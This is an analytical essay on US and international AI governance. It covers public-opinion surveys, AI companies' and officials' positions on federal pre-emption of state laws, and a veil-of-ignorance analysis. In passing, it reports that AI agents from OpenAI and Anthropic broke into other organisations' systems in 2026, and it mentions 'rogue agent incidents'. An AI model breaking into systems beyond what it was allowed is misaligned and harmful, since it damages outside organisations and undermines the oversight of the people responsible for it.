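*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the monitoring of the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% gave it a 10. The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems.

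The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who named some form of oversight, more than half chose either a partnership between countries or one between government and business. The US government and private firms each had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues treat people who answered "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of them may have distrusted every option on the list.

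People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a partnership between countries. Other things equal, someone who rated monitoring at 10 instead of 6 had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing such a partnership over "none of the above", about 1.6 times the odds of choosing the US government, and about 0.7 times the odds of choosing private firms. Someone who rated her concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 10 instead of 6 had about 1.7 times the odds of choosing the US government and 1.5 times the odds of choosing private firms, but she was no more likely to choose a partnership between countries.

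So Americans who fear the technology seem to prefer oversight by international bodies, while those who fear a rival country prefer oversight by their own country. A single measure of risk aversion would not show this difference, because it does not distinguish what people fear.

The two surveys are hard to compare. Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should write the rules, while the other survey's phrase "manage and operate" could mean either regulating AI or running it. The difference matters because someone could reasonably want one international regulator and many developers, as the debate about a single developer showed. Neither survey asked Americans to choose between state and federal rules, which is the choice Congress faces.

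Both surveys also took place before AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Lundgren and Tallberg expect people's experience of AI to change their opinions, much as accidents have changed attitudes to nuclear energy. AI has become a bigger political issue since the surveys. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

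### What AI companies ask for

OpenAI has changed its message several times. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that leading AI companies had shifted from asking for regulation to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China. According to Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), Lehane, who heads OpenAI's global affairs, argued in May 2026 that companies needed light regulation and perhaps a new public-private hybrid to manage their ties with government.

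In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) backed state laws that follow a common pattern. It also asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework, which would then displace state laws on the same frontier risks. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills. The bills cover independent assessors of AI, standards for auditors, protections for children and the screening of orders for synthetic genes.

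Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism" because states adopt similar laws first and Congress later turns them into a national one. He also wants compatible international standards, including for when developers should slow down or stop. OpenAI therefore supports state, national and international rules, though it wants Congress to have the final say over frontier safety within the United States.

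OpenAI's support for the bills may be partly tactical. It endorsed the four bills after California's legislature had passed them, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them the same day. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and reporters were still uncovering what its agents had done, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the bills. Lehane attributes the change in position to the recent jump in what AI models can do.

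Another explanation, from critics close to the White House, is that the leading companies want rules that raise smaller competitors' costs. Lehane's proposal would cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories, which weakens this explanation, at least until a smaller company gets close to the frontier. A company may also want binding rules so that its rivals have to be careful too.

Anthropic also wants mandatory federal rules, but it would leave more to the states. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give the government legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. Anthropic opposes displacing state law unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Even then, Anthropic (2026) would limit pre-emption to specific tasks such as testing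 for catastrophic risks. Companies that complied with the federal rules could still face lawsuits under state law.

This is consistent with an earlier statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a uniform federal approach is better than a patchwork of state laws. But Anthropic opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws because the freeze offered no federal alternative. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the freeze from a budget bill.

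How much the companies' conditions protect people depends on whether federal oversight is working before Congress displaces state laws. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes to build the federal framework on what state laws already have in common. In a critique, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the plan relies on tests, measurements and certified assessors that do not exist yet and will take years to develop. If Congress displaced state laws before then, nothing effective would replace them in the meantime.

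Other parts of the industry prefer that order. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (January 2026) asked Congress to block certain state laws temporarily while it developed a lasting framework. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, says he wants a consistent national standard, not pre-emption for its own sake. Keith reports that he points to state laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

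Supporting existing state laws may not burden the leading companies much. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

Developers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt, have more to fear from a central licence because they cannot recall a model after publishing it. Lehane argues that frontier safety rules should not become a way to restrict open models, and OpenAI has signed a letter saying that America needs both open and closed models. But OpenAI keeps its most capable systems closed, so its priorities may differ from those of a company that depends on publishing its models.

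Company employees know more than most people about the dangers, but may also own shares that would lose value if regulation slowed their employer. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit the industry in September and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". His accusation supports stronger outside control, but not control by any particular level of government. An employee who wanted to report a danger might value having several authorities to choose from, in case one was too close to the company. The Utah bill that the White House opposed would have let whistleblowers sue.

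### Officials and their own powers

The White House wants control at the national level. In March 2026 it urged Congress to replace the emerging patchwork of state laws with a single set of federal rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). Its framework called for a "minimally burdensome" standard. A presidential order had already cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, Broadband Breakfast reports. Trump has also rejected global rules.

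Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the administration's officials began to take the danger of AI much more seriously, in both their statements and their actions, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April. Bullock thought a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, was the best framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state laws.

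In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing that draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill, was one of them. He said three years is "a lifetime in AI", but he would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC also accepts a national standard, if Congress matches the strongest state protections.

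Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act as a federal minimum, but her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Even if he does, someone will have to decide when a state law is more protective than the federal one, which may be difficult if one law requires stricter audits and the other faster incident reports.

Leicht argues in *The New AI Policy Frontier* that policymakers generally favour central control because they find it hard to regain power they have given up. He cites the US government's mostly unsuccessful attempts to regain control over the internet from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses. He concludes that anyone proposing to spread AI more widely needs to explain why rival countries would not gain an advantage by centralising.

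The European Union already has a central regulator for general-purpose models. Lundgren and Tallberg find that the EU's emphasis on safety, public authority and international cooperation comes closest to what people in the seven countries want. The American approach of promoting innovation and leaving much to companies is furthest from these preferences, including those of Americans.

For countries without frontier developers, the survey measures what the public wants, which may differ from what governments would accept. People in Brazil and South Africa favoured international rules. Brazilians also slightly preferred company rules to government ones, perhaps because people look to other bodies when their state seems poorly equipped to regulate a complex technology. It would also cost these countries less to take part in a single world body than in many separate ones.

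### How well do the models predict these positions?

The table compares each group's position with the models. The judgements about each group's stakes and influence are rough, and "central" means different authorities in different rows.

| Group | Stakes | Influence over the central authority | Prediction | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | Cost of following many laws, harm from rivals' mistakes | Considerable in Washington | One national rule | One national rule, with state laws until then |
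| Open-model developers | Freedom to publish | Varies between companies | Lenient national rule, no world licence | OpenAI argues on their behalf for rules that do not restrict open models |
| Trump administration | Growth, lead over China | High in Washington, limited in a world body | National control at home and abroad | As predicted |
| State lawmakers | Residents' safety, their own powers | Low | State control except where danger crosses borders | Close to this for Fiefia |
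| EU institutions | Safety of people who use foreign models | High within Europe, limited elsewhere | Central within Europe, cooperation beyond it | As predicted |
| Countries without frontier developers | Exposure to danger, little of the profit | Low unless they have a vote | International rules if they have a vote | The public in Brazil and South Africa favours international rules |

Companies prefer one national rule even if it might be strict. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 50 states has an independent 5% chance of passing a law so demanding that a company must change its models everywhere. The chance that at least one state passes such a law is 92%. The company would rather deal with Congress alone, even if Congress had a 20% chance of passing an equally demanding law. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the strictest authority can decide for everyone.

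If only the five largest states could force such a change, the chance that at least one would do so would be 23%, and the company would have little reason to prefer Congress. It would also worry less if states copied each other, as they would under reverse federalism, because their decisions would no longer be independent. A federal minimum that left stricter state laws in place would be the worst of these arrangements for the company, because a demanding rule could come from either level. If all 50 states could force a change, the chance of such a rule would be 94%.

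Anthropic's willingness to leave so much to the states is harder to explain this way. The company may fear a weak federal law more than the cost of complying with several state laws, or it may expect to meet strict standards more easily than its competitors.

Trahan's federal minimum resembles the result in *Decentralization and Ideology*, where a leader often controls the hostile region and leaves the friendly one free. A minimum binds states with weak laws but lets California go further. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. They cannot count on passing the federal rule they want, so they have another reason to leave strict states free to regulate.

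A region is friendly in that model if it agrees with the central government on policy. The White House's opposition to a bill in Republican Utah is consistent with this, because the bill placed duties on developers that the administration did not want, whichever party proposed them.

These comparisons are a weak test of the models, because it is easy to find an interest that fits a position once the position is known. A stronger test would predict how a group will react when its influence changes. For example, if the White House began supporting a federal minimum after losing control of Congress, that would suggest its earlier position depended on who would write the rules. If companies stopped asking for a national rule when Congress became likely to pass a strict one, that would suggest they care more about having lighter rules than uniform ones.

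Groups can also agree on the level of government but disagree about the rules. OpenAI and the White House have both asked for national rules, but OpenAI's list includes mandatory tests and independent assessment, while the White House framework put more weight on keeping the regulatory burden low. Someone choosing between a strict state law and a weak federal one might care much more about how strict the law is than about which government passed it.

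### What would they choose behind a veil?

Nobody has asked these groups to choose behind a veil of ignorance, so any answer is an inference. Behind a complete veil there would be no separate groups, since nobody would know whether she was a company executive in San Francisco or a farmer in Brazil. It is still useful to ask which of its arguments each group would accept if its members did not know their own position in society.

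Behind the veil, a White House official would not know which party would hold federal power. Suppose she values a national AI rule at 10 if her side writes it and at −10 if the other side does. Leaving the matter to the states is worth 0 to her, because half the country would follow each side's approach. With the mean-variance form and a *b* of 0.02, a national rule is worth 7.3 to her if she is 90% sure that her side will write it, but −2 if the chance is even. Behind the veil, she would therefore prefer state control, unless it exposed people to dangers from other states and avoiding them was worth more than 2 to her.

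A company executive could still argue that conflicting state laws waste money, since customers and small businesses bear part of the cost. She would have less reason to want a weak national rule, because she might turn out to work for an organisation that another company's AI agent broke into. A developer of open models could still argue that people benefit from models they can run themselves, but would also have to consider the risk of being harmed by a model that nobody could withdraw.

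State lawmakers could still argue that states can respond when Congress is slow, but they would no longer have an interest in protecting their own office. An employee could no longer count on her shares to compensate her for the danger. These changes would probably bring the groups closer to Fiefia's division, with national rules for catastrophic risks and state rules for most others.

People behind a veil of ignorance might still disagree about whether states should be able to add stricter rules for catastrophic risks. Those who mainly feared that a dangerous AI system would be allowed would want state rules as a second safeguard, while those who mainly feared losing new medicines would worry that one large state could delay them for the whole country. Choosing between these errors requires estimating how likely each is and how much harm it would do, and the veil does not provide those estimates.

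The international level would probably remain the hardest to settle. An American or Chinese official who did not know which country she would live in would have less reason to defend her country's lead and more reason to want protection from both countries' mistakes. She might still reject a world authority if she thought it was more likely to be abused than to prevent a catastrophe.

The surveys are only a limited guide to what such people would choose. Lundgren and Tallberg's average gives the seven countries roughly equal weight, but someone equally likely to be anyone in them would have about a four-in-five chance of living in China or India. China's public prefers national rules and India's prefers international ones, so an average weighted by population might not show the same lead for international rules. Respondents also knew which country they lived in, and a veil of ignorance might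 change their answers, as it did for many people in Weidinger and colleagues' harvesting game.
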